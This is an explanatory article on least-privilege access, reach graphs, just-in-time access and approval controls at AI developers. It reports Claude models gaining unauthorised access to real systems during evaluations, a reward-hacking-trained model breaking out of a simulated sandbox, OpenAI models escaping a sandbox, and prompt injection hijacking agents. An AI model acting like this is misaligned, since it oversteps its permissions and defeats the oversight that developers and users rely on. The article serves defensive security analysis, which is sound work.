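# Least-privilege access and the removal of internal applications as security measures at AI developers

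## What there is to protect inside an AI developer, and from whom

Least privilege is a computer security rule that every person, program and AI agent on a network should hold only the permissions its current job needs. Organisations usually combine it with a second measure, which is to switch off internal applications and shared services they can do without and revoke the credentials that gave access to them. Both ideas are old and come from outside AI research. Companies that train large AI models have turned to them in earnest because they keep very valuable files on the same network that their staff, automated accounts and thousands of AI agents use every day, and any of these users could be compromised or misbehave.

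### The systems inside

The most valuable files are the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's supervision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers over the inputs and outputs of its released models to block prohibited cyber activity, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A thief who runs the weights on his own machines avoids those classifiers.

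Model weights can't be locked away, because they are in regular use. Training clusters, which are large groups of linked machines with AI chips, repeatedly update them, and the servers that handle customer requests have to load them. Researchers and internal agents query new models before release, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced for testing. A fair number of accounts therefore have a legitimate need to access the weights or the systems that run them, and an attacker could get in through any of those accounts.

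Beyond this core, an AI developer has the ordinary systems of a software company. Code repositories hold the training code and much of the research. Build systems turn that code into running software, so a change secretly made there reaches every machine that runs the result. Package registries store ready-made components for the build systems to fetch. Document search indexes plans, memos and meeting notes, which sometimes contain passwords pasted in by mistake. The developer also holds its customers' questions, files and conversations. Nearly everyone's work depends on the package registry and the search tool, so they connect parts of the company that are otherwise separate.

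Theft is only one of the threats an AI developer faces. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) relays a classification of security violations that still fits AI developers fairly well. An intruder may read information without authorization (for example, by copying weights), change it (by tampering with training code), or stop authorized users from using it (by crashing a cluster). The paper adds that an intruder can change information without seeing it, so an account that can write to a repository is dangerous even if it can't read anything there.

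### Five terms

A *principal* is anything that can hold permissions: a person, an automated account or an AI agent. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability. If a whole family shares one library card, for example, the library records loans and fines against that card, and the librarian cannot tell who lost a book.

A *permission* is a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to changing it. In the 1975 paper's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for her flights. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level.

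A *service account* is an account for software rather than for a person. For example, a payroll program uses one to log in to the bank each month. The account keeps working after the employee who set it up leaves.

A *credential* is what a principal presents to prove who it is, such as a password, a digital key or a token. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a guard at a door who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. A hotel key card works this way, and opens the room for whoever carries it.

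A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment in which code or an AI agent runs. Mistakes made inside it do little harm as long as the isolation holds.

### Least privilege and least functionality

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. The sixth, least privilege, requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer's 1974 version, which the computer scientist Seamons quotes in his course slides, applied to every program but only to privileged users.

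According to "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of privilege less likely. If someone has misused a privilege, auditors need to examine only the few programs that held it. The rule also helps engineers who can build internal barriers decide where to put them. The paper gives the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example of the same idea outside computing.

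These reasons rest on the rather pessimistic premise that security is hard to prove. Security means preventing *all* unauthorised use, so one would have to show that every possible threat had been foreseen. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems, users had always managed to write programs that obtained information they had no right to. If some protection is going to fail, it matters how much that failure exposes. They did not treat their principles as laws, but a design that violates one may have a problem, and its designers should review it.

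The principle has since become an official control, AC-6 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. This catalogue of safeguards is maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, and its current fifth revision dates from September 2020. AC-6 tells organisations to allow users, and processes acting for them, only the access that is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". It also notes that an organisation may need more accounts and roles to achieve least privilege, because one broad account has to become several narrow ones. Its optional enhancements include periodically reviewing whether each privilege is still needed and logging every use of a powerful function.

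Many of these controls leave details for each organisation to specify. For instance, NIST says that certain software must not run with higher privileges than the person running it, but lets each organisation decide which software. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, a set of rules from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, applies this restriction to all software except what the provider has explicitly documented. AC-6's generality makes it easy to apply to an AI developer, but also lets a company adopt the control while interpreting "necessary" very broadly.

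The companion rule for software is *least functionality*, control CM-7 in the same catalogue. It requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only the capabilities essential to its mission, and to prohibit or restrict the functions, ports, protocols, software and services it does not need. In its discussion of the control, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, NIST advises organisations to consider removing unused software and, where feasible, to give each component a single function. AC-6 limits what an account may do with a service, whereas CM-7 covers whether the service should be running at all, and a company that removes an internal application no longer has to get its permissions right.

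### Four sources of harm

The familiar threat is an outside intruder, either a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, that wants the model weights, the customer data or a foothold from which to reach them. Such an intruder rarely needs to defeat every security control, because a stolen credential gives the intruder the same access as its owner.

The second source of threat is people who already have authorised access. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared computer system was that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. Some employees sell secrets, but many more are careless and run a command against the wrong system or leave a key in a public file. In its discussion of logging under AC-6, NIST describes misuse by authorised users, whether intentional or unintentional, and misuse by outsiders who have taken over an account as a serious and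 ongoing concern.

AI agents brought a third. An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, for example to search email, read a web page, run code or write a file. An attacker can plant instructions in a page or document that the agent is likely to open, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker often needs no deep knowledge of the system, since plain sentences can be enough. The flaw is hard to remove, it explains, since agents are useful partly because they take up new instructions as they work. For example, an agent could not learn to use a tool if the tool's documentation did not change what the agent does. An employee's agent that obeys a planted instruction keeps the credentials it had before.

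In the last case, the model oversteps by itself, usually in pursuit of the task it was given. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Someone had misconfigured an outside partner's test environment and left internet access open. Anthropic's preliminary finding was a mixture of motivated reasoning and recklessness: the instructions had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, the models may have explained away evidence to the contrary, and they were willing to do harm to solve a narrow exercise. The company also partly blames the test set-up.

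Those incidents took place outside Anthropic's own systems, but Anthropic has also run an experiment on what a model might do inside them. It deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards, then placed it in simulated scenarios where another language model faked the results of every action. The model showed a tendency to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated internal infrastructure. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is evidence that faulty training can lead to such behavior without an attacker, but it does not measure how often a production model would behave this way.

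### Why the same limits bear on all four

The four have little in common in motive, and most defences are specific to one of them. Vetting new staff does not prevent prompt injection, for example, and training the model better does not stop a bribed engineer. But each of the four has to act through some principal, and a permission check compares the request with the permissions that principal holds, regardless of the reason for the request. If an account cannot read the weights, a thief who stole its password cannot use it to read them, and neither can a tired employee, a hijacked agent or an overzealous one.

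In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons or evades oversight. He therefore uses a single threat model for compromised and misaligned agents. Defences that rely on recognising bad behaviour are weaker. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical language-model gatekeeper that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time; an attacker who can keep trying will look for the 1% of cases in which it fails. An ordinary permission check gives the same answer every time, provided it runs outside the model it restrains.

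The argument has substantial limits. People can still abuse permissions their jobs require, so an engineer who must handle weights can copy them. Permission checks also fail if the checking mechanism itself is broken, as happened when OpenAI's models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. After such an escape, what the principal can do depends on the limits on the next system and on which other accounts and services it can use indirectly. Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven real attacks on agents and trace only a minority to violations of least privilege. Most involved a failure to control where information flowed, which an agent can cause while using only permissions it properly holds.

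### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, and gave it priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic published its reasons at the end of August, saying that its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses" and naming three causes.

One was that Claude Mythos, its new model that spring, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Their resources matter because a defence that is adequate against one attacker may fail against another. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That is a respectable defence against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can get through them all in about half a second. Similarly, when a developer's model becomes valuable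 enough to interest a state, its defences become weaker relative to its likely attackers, even if nothing on its network has changed.

Another was that the company had begun to use autonomous agents internally on a scale that "traditional access and monitoring approaches weren't built for". Noyan's account of ordinary companies suggests that the trouble is unused permissions. Employers give a human employee every permission the role might require, because nobody could work out a new set for each task. Many have set up agents the same way, which leaves every credential exposed whether or not the current task uses it. This is a minor problem with a few agents, but thousands of them hold a large number of permissions they aren't using.

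The last was the pace of building. New infrastructure brings new accounts, connections and default settings faster than a security team of fixed capacity can review them. Anthropic concluded that its security had to grow with its infrastructure.

By then the company also had a longer list of adversaries. Besides the usual theft of weights and intellectual property, Anthropic says it must now guard against its own models breaking out of its systems, and against models, its own or others', that somebody has turned against it. Among other measures, it cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access (permission held all the time, in use or not) to systems containing weights or customer data, and retired shared internal services. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, a sacrifice that gives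 some reason to believe its stated worry. However, this information comes from the company itself, which doesn't say how many accounts lost access or which services it retired.

Anthropic has acknowledged that the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners run. The July incidents happened in the partner-run evaluations, in an environment with open internet access, and tighter permissions on Anthropic's internal network would not have stopped them.

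## How far one compromised account can reach

A company can easily list what each account may do, but the list understates the harm the account can cause. Many of the things an account may use are programs with their own permissions, which an attacker who controls the account can try to exploit. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish an account's permissions from its authority, which is the whole range of resources it may access and effects it may produce. The company has to work out this authority because it can't simply look it up as it can with permissions.

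Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* gives an example from ordinary office networks. Bob uses his own workstation to administer a domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to a Windows network. Even if he is its only administrator, anyone else with administrator rights on his workstation can take over his account and then the controller. Those people also log in to other machines for work, and an intruder on any of those machines has a path to the controller, so it is only as safe as the least protected of them.

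### Accounts, services and data as a graph

A directed graph consists of points (nodes) and one-way arrows between them (edges). Here every account, service and body of data is a node. An edge runs from one node to another if whoever controls the one can use, control or read the other. The reach of an account *a*, written R(*a*), is the set of all nodes one can get to from *a* by following edges, over any number of steps. V(R(*a*)) is the total value of the data in that set, counting each body of data once. If p(*a*) is the chance that account *a* is compromised or misbehaves in a given year, the expected damage is

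D = Σ p(*a*) × V(R(*a*)),

where the sum runs over all accounts.

Suppose an AI agent can directly open a code repository worth 30 (the values here are invented). It is also allowed to use a document assistant that reads all the company's documents, worth 10; a build system whose service account reads the model weights, worth 100; and an analytics application that reads customer data, worth 60. The agent has direct access to assets worth 30, but its reach, which includes everything those applications can read, is 200.

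| Invented values | Code | Documents | Weights | Customer data | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 200 |
| Build account loses its right to read weights | 30 | 10 | – | 60 | 100 |
| Analytics application retired as well | 30 | 10 | – | – | 40 |

Removing the build account's right halves the agent's reach without changing the agent's own permissions. Retiring the analytics application then cuts that reach to 40, and the agent can still work on the code. If the company runs 1,000 such agents and each has a one in a thousand chance of compromise (again invented), their share of the expected damage falls from 200 to 100 and then to 40. Changing one service account therefore reduces the expected damage as much as narrowing the permissions of all 1,000 agents one by one.

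The formula counts the weights once for each agent, even though an intruder who takes over many agents through the same flaw would gain little by stealing them twice, so it is better to treat D as an upper bound for the edges in the graph. The formula also treats every edge as certain to work. The build system might reject a hijacked agent's request, but drawing the edge means that the company isn't relying on that rejection.

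In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) drew up such a graph for one large organisation, using eight and a half days of login records from March 2007 that covered about 198,000 machines and 92,000 accounts. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen machines as starting points. From each of 981 of them, an intruder could have gone on to compromise more than 1,000 others, assuming that people kept logging in to the same machines. Even if no login recurred and each login credential vanished immediately, an intruder starting from the median machine could have compromised 700 others within a day.

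The program Heat-ray looked for edges whose removal would do most to break up the graph, and administrators could reject any proposal that would stop people working. After ten rounds, only 41 of 1,000 starting machines still led to more than 1,000 others. Rules of thumb that looked at one account or group at a time did much worse. Removing rights from the groups that linked the most accounts to the most machines, while also confining powerful accounts to one machine each, left more than 240 starting machines that still led to more than 1,000 others. It is hard to tell from an account's own entry how much its permissions matter. These results were calculated on a graph of one organisation, long before AI agents, and nobody tested them with real intrusions.

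### Services that act for their callers

The agent can reach the weights through the build system only if it can get the build system to use its rights on the agent's behalf. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy", from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), for a service with broad rights that acts wrongly for a caller with narrow ones.

Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers shared a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also contained the billing records. A customer then named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

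Each program worked as intended. Hardy considers making the compiler check file names, but finds no rule that works. Customers have good reasons to send output to other directories, and some may legitimately write to the compiler's own directory. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its caller and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some of its applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

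Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one. Hardy was not neutral, since he was the senior architect at Key Logic, which built an operating system on this principle. However, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, which fits his view that the choice between them matters.

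The document assistant in the example is a potential confused deputy. It can read everything, so unless it checks what the caller may see, an agent entitled to three documents can use it to get information from all the others. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Once an agent logs in to a tool server, it can use every tool there without a further check. The tools all run with the server's privileges, so a request that looks minor can set off a sensitive action.

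*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents bring the old problem back because the user who wants something done, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The paper also treats prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, since an email has no authority but its text can lead an agent to use the user's authority. It therefore uses one graph to track who delegated authority to whom, and another to track where information came from and where it can flow. A graph of permissions alone would not connect a stranger who writes an email to the agent that reads it, though the stranger may gain all of the agent's access.

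### Approval powers and chains of agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is necessary but insufficient for AI agents because of gatekeeping and composition. In gatekeeping, an agent with no access to sensitive data may have the power to approve someone else's access, and a review that checks permissions one by one may underestimate that power. In composition, what an agent can bring about depends partly on the agents it can influence, so a chain of permissions that look harmless individually may be dangerous together. The paper proposes "least autonomy" as an additional test.

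His theory starts with a tree of the company, in which the whole company branches into divisions, departments and finally resources. An action is an operation on a resource. The distance between two actions on different resources is

d(*a*, *b*) = F × 2^−(2k + 1),

where k is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit containing both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Actions in the same department are thus close together, while actions in different divisions are far apart. Parisel calls d a blast radius, though most engineers use that term for reach.

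Two agents U and V "meet" if U can write to something V reads, or if they can communicate directly. If they meet, U's influence potential over V is the largest distance between anything U may write and anything V may read. For agents that communicate directly, it covers all the actions of both. The influence graph has an edge from U to V if they meet and this potential is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. U's *effective autonomy* consists of its own actions plus those of every agent reachable from U along the edges.

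A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a set budget, τ.
- The company has explicitly authorised every edge in the influence graph.
- No two agents meet the test for collusion.

Under this definition, two agents can count as colluding without intending to. They do if one can influence the other and at least one of them can approve access that the other would use. They also do if the influence connects areas that company policy requires to be separate.

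In Parisel's invented example, a requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue, and a deciding agent reads the queue and can release a resource to the requester. The influence potential from requester to decider is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, exactly the chosen θ. Both agents stay well below the budget of 0.5, and the company has authorised the edge. The pair still fails because the requester can shape the evidence the decider relies on.

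### Whether a graph answers the argument

Graph analysis can easily handle composition, because effective autonomy is just reach computed over agents and their actions. The argument is therefore an objection to lists of permissions, not to graph analysis.

Approval requirements are harder to represent in a graph. Suppose an account may read the weights only after a separate approver agrees. An ordinary edge from the account to the weights would imply that the account can read them without approval, but leaving the edge out would hide the danger that an intruder takes over both the account and the approver. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that a graph of ordinary edges cannot represent this correctly, because anything two accounts can reach together in such a graph is already within reach of one of them. He concludes that two agents may together reach something forbidden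 that neither can reach alone, so checking them separately gives no guarantee.

The solution is to allow rules with several conditions. A rule (S, T) means that whoever has everything in S also gets everything in T. An intruder who starts with a set A can reach the *closure* of A, which is found by adding T for every rule whose S is already complete and repeating this until nothing changes. This calculation is fast even for large systems. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) defines A as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden, and treats an ordinary directed graph as the special case in which S and T have one member each. An equivalent method is to add a node to the graph that an intruder can reach only after reaching all the nodes that lead to it.

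In the invented example, suppose the build account can use the weights only with the approval of a second agent, which has no other access. The build account's reach is then 100 and the approver's is 0, but an intruder who controls both has a reach of 200. The formula for D captures this difference only if it includes joint compromises. If the build account also writes the evidence the approver relies on, there is an edge from the build account to the approver, and the build account alone again has a reach of 200. This is Parisel's case of the requester and the decider, and computing the closure detects it.

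Such joint conditions are common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool runs from public benchmarks. The runs were ordinary tasks, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how often joint conditions are dangerous. He admits that security researchers have studied escalation through combined rights for decades. He also has a provisional patent on his method, so he stands to benefit if it is seen as important.

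I think Parisel is right about permission-by-permission review, but a graph with joint conditions answers most of his argument. His own graph drops edges below θ, so the collusion test may entirely miss two agents whose resources all lie in one department, a gap that plain reach doesn't have. An AI developer might well keep its training code, build system and weights in a single engineering branch. Parisel also acknowledges that the model ignores time and the order of actions, and that people have to supply the tree, the labels and the approval relations by hand.

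Some limits concern quantity, which reach does not measure. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two other agents that may each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record where they check for an existing reservation and make their own in a single indivisible step before buying. Similarly, many agents that may each export a small amount of data could together export a large amount. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

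### Missing edges and layers that fail together

A graph contains only known edges. Microsoft points out that a software vulnerability can suddenly let an attacker create a new edge, and that a person who uses the same password on two separate networks creates a hidden one. OpenAI's models left their sandbox through an unknown vulnerability, which was a missing edge of this kind. The record of known permissions may also be out of date. Dunagan and colleagues collected data on administrator rights only periodically, and note that a compromised machine can give false information about who has those rights on it.

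An edge may also allow more access than the inventory records. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential properly, yet the agent can send anything to anyone. Calculated reach is too high where a service would have refused a request and too low where the inventory omits an edge or records it too narrowly, and nobody knows how large the underestimate is.

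Since some edges will be missing, it makes sense to have several layers of defence. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend predictable checks at different levels, such as hardware, operating system, application and network. An extra layer helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer misses one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, two layers miss 1% of attacks and three miss 0.1%. But if half of each layer's failures come from a login service they all rely on, and so happen at the same time, two layers miss about 5.3% and three miss about 5.0%, so the third adds almost nothing. Any shared dependency has this effect to some degree.

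Microsoft gives common examples of such dependencies: one administrator password used on many machines, a server that distributes software updates, and an authority that issues login certificates. A graph can show each one as a node with edges to everything that relies on it, provided someone thinks to include it.

AI monitoring may introduce a less visible dependency. If a developer uses one model to review an AI agent's actions and the two had similar training, text that misleads the agent may well mislead the reviewer too. A fixed permission check outside both models doesn't have this weakness, but an intruder who controls the login service may still get past it.

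## Reducing permanent access for staff and automated accounts

A permission check is only as strict as its list of permissions, and that list tends to grow. Staff who change projects keep their old rights, and a script written for one migration may keep its account for years. Much of this is standing access, which stays in force even when nobody is using it. A thief who steals such an account can do everything its owner could do, even when the owner is not working.

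To reduce permanent access, engineers first list the company's accounts and permissions. Later steps will miss any account that isn't on this list. The engineers then remove the accounts and permissions nobody needs and replace most of the remaining permissions with just-in-time access, which someone requests for a stated purpose and which expires after a short period.

### Listing every account and permission

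The list has to include staff accounts, service accounts and loose credentials, such as a key saved in a script, which anyone who finds it can use. Each service account also needs a named owner, because otherwise nobody can say whether the account still needs its access. A company that rents computers from several cloud providers has to merge several lists that use different names for the same things. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, probably has to do this. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described research systems built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but its undated job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* is for a team that protects model weights and customer data across multiple clouds.

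Permissions inherited from groups make the list harder to read. Administrators usually put people into groups and assign each group one or more roles, which are bundles of permissions. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for ChatGPT Edu*, a guide for customers of one of OpenAI's products, explains that a user with several roles has all their permissions combined, and that a rule allowing something overrides a rule denying it. Under these rules, a contractor whose contractor role forbids a tool can still use it if he also belongs to a project group that allows it. Someone who looks only at the contractor role will think he can't. OpenAI's internal systems may follow other rules, but any system with groups needs a list of each person's effective permissions, which combines the permissions from every group the person belongs to, including groups inside other groups.

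The list should also show who can add members to each group, because those people can give themselves the group's rights at any time.

### Comparing permissions with use

Engineers then compare each permission with the logs. If nobody has used a permission for 90 days, say, it becomes a candidate for removal.

Removing permissions because logs show no recent use works badly for those that people need rarely but urgently, such as permissions to restore model weights from a backup, replace a master encryption key or shut down a training cluster in an emergency. If someone needs such a permission once a year on average, at unpredictable times, the chance that 90 days of logs show no use of it is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. For a full year of logs, the chance is still 37%. A company that relies on logs alone will remove many of these permissions, and may find out only during the emergency. Owners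 have to mark them by hand beforehand, so that the company can move them to a sealed emergency account that sets off an alarm when someone opens it.

Logs can also make a permission look more necessary than it is. A backup program may read an entire data store when it needs only one folder, and a log that records only "opened the store" won't show this. If five programs share a service account, a permission that one of them uses will seem necessary for the account, so engineers need to give each program its own account before they can trust the comparison. An intruder's activity also appears in the logs, which could persuade a reviewer to keep the permission the intruder is exploiting.

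An employee may keep a permission after it is deleted from their own entry, because a group they belong to still grants it. Deleting the permission from a role may also take it away from other people who need it. OpenAI warns in its customer documentation that editing a role shared by several groups affects all of them. It also tells customers who are setting up access to its GPT-6 Astra model to review all assigned roles, not just the one they are editing. A cautious engineer disables a permission for some weeks before deleting it, so that it can be restored within a minute if a process such as month-end accounting fails.

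### Access on request

Some permissions will remain after this comparison because people need them, though usually not all the time. An engineer may have to inspect a file of model weights on Tuesday afternoon and not again until the following week. Just-in-time access gives the engineer permission for that afternoon only.

In June 2024, OpenAI described a system of this kind, an internal service called AccessManager. Employees requested a role, and a written policy, which could be strict or flexible depending on the resource, determined who could approve it. For sensitive resources, the permission expired after a set period unless somebody renewed it. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service to suggest suitable roles when an employee searched for a resource, because people who don't know that a narrow role exists tend to ask for a broad one. The employee still had to choose the role,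 and where the policy required approval, a human approver could catch a bad suggestion.

Exposure can be measured in *account-hours*, one for each hour that one account can read the weights. Suppose 200 accounts at a company have permanent access. The exposure is then 200 × 168 = 33,600 account-hours a week. If only 30 accounts need access, for 4 hours a week each, just-in-time access reduces the exposure to 30 × 4 = 120 account-hours a week, a reduction by a factor of 280. Cutting the number of accounts contributes a factor of about 6.7, and cutting the hours contributes a factor of 42.

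The factor of 280 applies to a thief who steals an account and tries it at a random moment. But an intruder who controls an engineer's account for the whole week can wait until she opens her access and use the same four hours. The time limit still leaves him less time to copy files and confines his activity to hours when she may notice something odd. The main gain against this intruder is that 170 accounts can no longer read the weights at all.

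Automated accounts need a different arrangement because a server that answers customers has to load the weights whenever it restarts, even when nobody is there to approve a request. Engineers can tie the permission to the job, so that the scheduling software grants it when the job starts and withdraws it when the job ends. Anyone who can edit the schedule can then obtain the permission, so the schedule needs as much protection as the weights. AI agents change tasks so often that their permissions need to be worked out for each task.

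### A second person's approval

All of this assumes that an intruder can't simply ask for access and get it. If he can, the permission is standing access with an extra step. Let *n* be the number of accounts that may request access, and *q* the share of the remaining hours in which an intruder who controls one of them could obtain approval. The weekly exposure in the example is then

E = 120 + *q* × (168*n* − 120).

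| Account-hours a week (invented) | Intruder's requests always fail | Succeed a tenth of the time | Always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 accounts may ask | 120 | 612 | 5,040 |
| All 200 may ask | 120 | 3,468 | 33,600 |

The bottom right-hand figure is the same as the company's original exposure. A company could easily end up there by accident if it switched to just-in-time access, let everyone who used to have permanent access request it, and approved requests automatically to avoid annoying them. It would record 120 account-hours of use each week, but an intruder in any of the 200 accounts could open the weights at will. The number of accounts allowed to request access therefore matters as much as the number that request it.

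For model weights, developers try to keep *q* low by requiring another person to approve access. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "separation of privilege", and the standard example is a bank safe-deposit box that needs two keys. In 2024 OpenAI required multiple parties to approve access to research storage containing weights.

Requiring a second person's approval helps only if the intruder doesn't also control an approver's account. Suppose that any one of 20 colleagues can approve a request, and that an intruder has a 1% chance of controlling each colleague's account, independently of the others. The chance that the intruder controls at least one approver's account is about 18%. With 3 possible approvers it is about 3%, but requests take longer to be approved. The chances are probably not independent in practice, because all 20 colleagues are likely to log in through the same service.

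The approver must also be willing to refuse. Someone who receives forty requests a day and has never seen a bad one will start approving them without reading them, and an intruder can write a plausible reason. It helps if the request points to assigned work that the approver can look up independently. The company also has to stop people from approving their own requests from another account, and require a second person to approve changes to the approval policy so that an administrator can't turn the rule off, take what they want and turn it back on.

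A developer can require a second person to approve the software that loads the weights, since servers load them thousands of times and nobody can approve each load. In 2024, OpenAI's arrangements required multiple parties to approve infrastructure code before it was merged into the deployed version. OpenAI also restricted who could create or start the automated pipelines that build and test this infrastructure, because those pipelines can use stored passwords and keys. Otherwise, an engineer who could alter a pipeline alone could have used its service account to get access that required approval for the engineer's own account.

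A person whose access request was properly approved may still misuse what he sees. According to the indictment described in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, Google had restricted sensitive AI files to a subset of its employees and kept logs of staff activity. Prosecutors alleged that one of its engineers nevertheless copied more than 500 files over almost a year. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026, The Indian Express reported. His job included developing software for Google's supercomputing data centres, so a colleague might well have approved his requests. If his access had expired every few hours, he would have had to request it repeatedly, and his colleagues would have had more chances to question why he needed it.

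### Credentials that outlive permissions

A credential may keep working after the permission it was issued under expires. Many services accept a token, a small digital pass, without checking whether the permission behind it still exists. Auth0, which sells login software, tells customers that after they delete an application's permission, anyone holding a token can keep making requests until the token expires. It recommends issuing short-lived tokens.

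In the example above, suppose each token lasts 12 hours and an engineer gets a new one in the last minute of her four-hour session. She then has access for nearly 16 hours. If all 30 engineers did this, the exposure would be about 480 account-hours a week instead of 120, while the approval system would still record 120.

Short lifetimes also reduce the value of a stolen credential. If someone steals a 90-day key at a random moment, it has 45 days left on average, whereas a one-hour token has 30 minutes. Short lifetimes help most when the thief found the credential somewhere other than the machine that uses it, for example in a public file. An intruder who is still on that machine can request a new token as the legitimate program does.

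The program also needs a lasting way to prove its identity to the service that issues tokens. If it uses a password saved in a settings file, the company has only moved its long-lived secret elsewhere. OpenAI's 2024 approach was to store such secrets in a key management service and let only authorised programs and users retrieve them. The service that issues tokens also becomes critical, because every program depends on it and an intruder who controls it can issue tokens to himself.

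### Rights that grow back

Access rights build up again even after a thorough clean-up. People get extra access when they join projects, cover for absent colleagues or respond to emergencies, and few remember to give it back. Software also accumulates rights, for example under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting applications act on a user's behalf. According to Authlete, which makes authorization software, an application can request different privileges at different times, and the new ones add to the old.

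In the example, the thirty engineers together add 120 account-hours a week. A single temporary exception that nobody ends becomes permanent access and adds another 168. Even if the company's approval system otherwise works perfectly, that one exception more than doubles its exposure, to 288.

Companies review permissions at fixed intervals. If a permission becomes unnecessary at a random time and the reviewer always notices, it remains for six months on average with annual reviews and six weeks with quarterly ones. But a manager who receives a list of 300 permissions with cryptic names will probably confirm them all, because removing one may break something and keeping it causes him no trouble. If reviewers catch only half of the unnecessary permissions each time, the average rises to eighteen months with annual reviews and four and a half months with quarterly ones, which is still slightly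 shorter than the six months with perfect annual reviews.

Permissions are safer if they expire unless somebody renews them, as AccessManager's did for sensitive resources, because access then ends if a manager overlooks it. This safeguard fails if people renew permissions out of habit or have a script do it. OpenAI also kept the intended configuration of its infrastructure in code and enforced it on every change, usually several times a day. If such code includes permissions, enforcing it can remove a right that somebody added by hand, but it will also restore any unneeded right written into the code.

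More recently, OpenAI has used AI models to search its systems for weaknesses, including excessive permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. These searches could find unneeded permissions between reviews, including combinations that a manager would miss. They also require an account that can inspect permissions across the company, which an intruder could use to learn which accounts can reach which systems.

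### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic's reported cut in standing access covers human and automated accounts, and applies to whole systems that contain model weights or customer data. Covering whole systems is sensible because someone who administers a machine can often read its files without explicit permission to do so.

Anthropic published no counts. In the invented example, its statement would be true of a cut from 200 accounts to 190 or from 200 to 30, but the first would leave 31,920 account-hours of weekly exposure and the second 5,040. The company also doesn't say whether those who lost permanent access can now request access, or who approves requests. It set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work, and says that most teams had met them by early summer. That suggests somebody was measuring progress, but Anthropic hasn't published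 the criteria.

OpenAI has said more about its mechanisms, mostly in the 2024 description, which is now a historical document, though OpenAI (2025) still referred readers to it in an update on its voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, again lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights, along with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and detailed logging. In it, OpenAI also promises to regularly review the controls on who may use unreleased models through an interface, but does not say how often.

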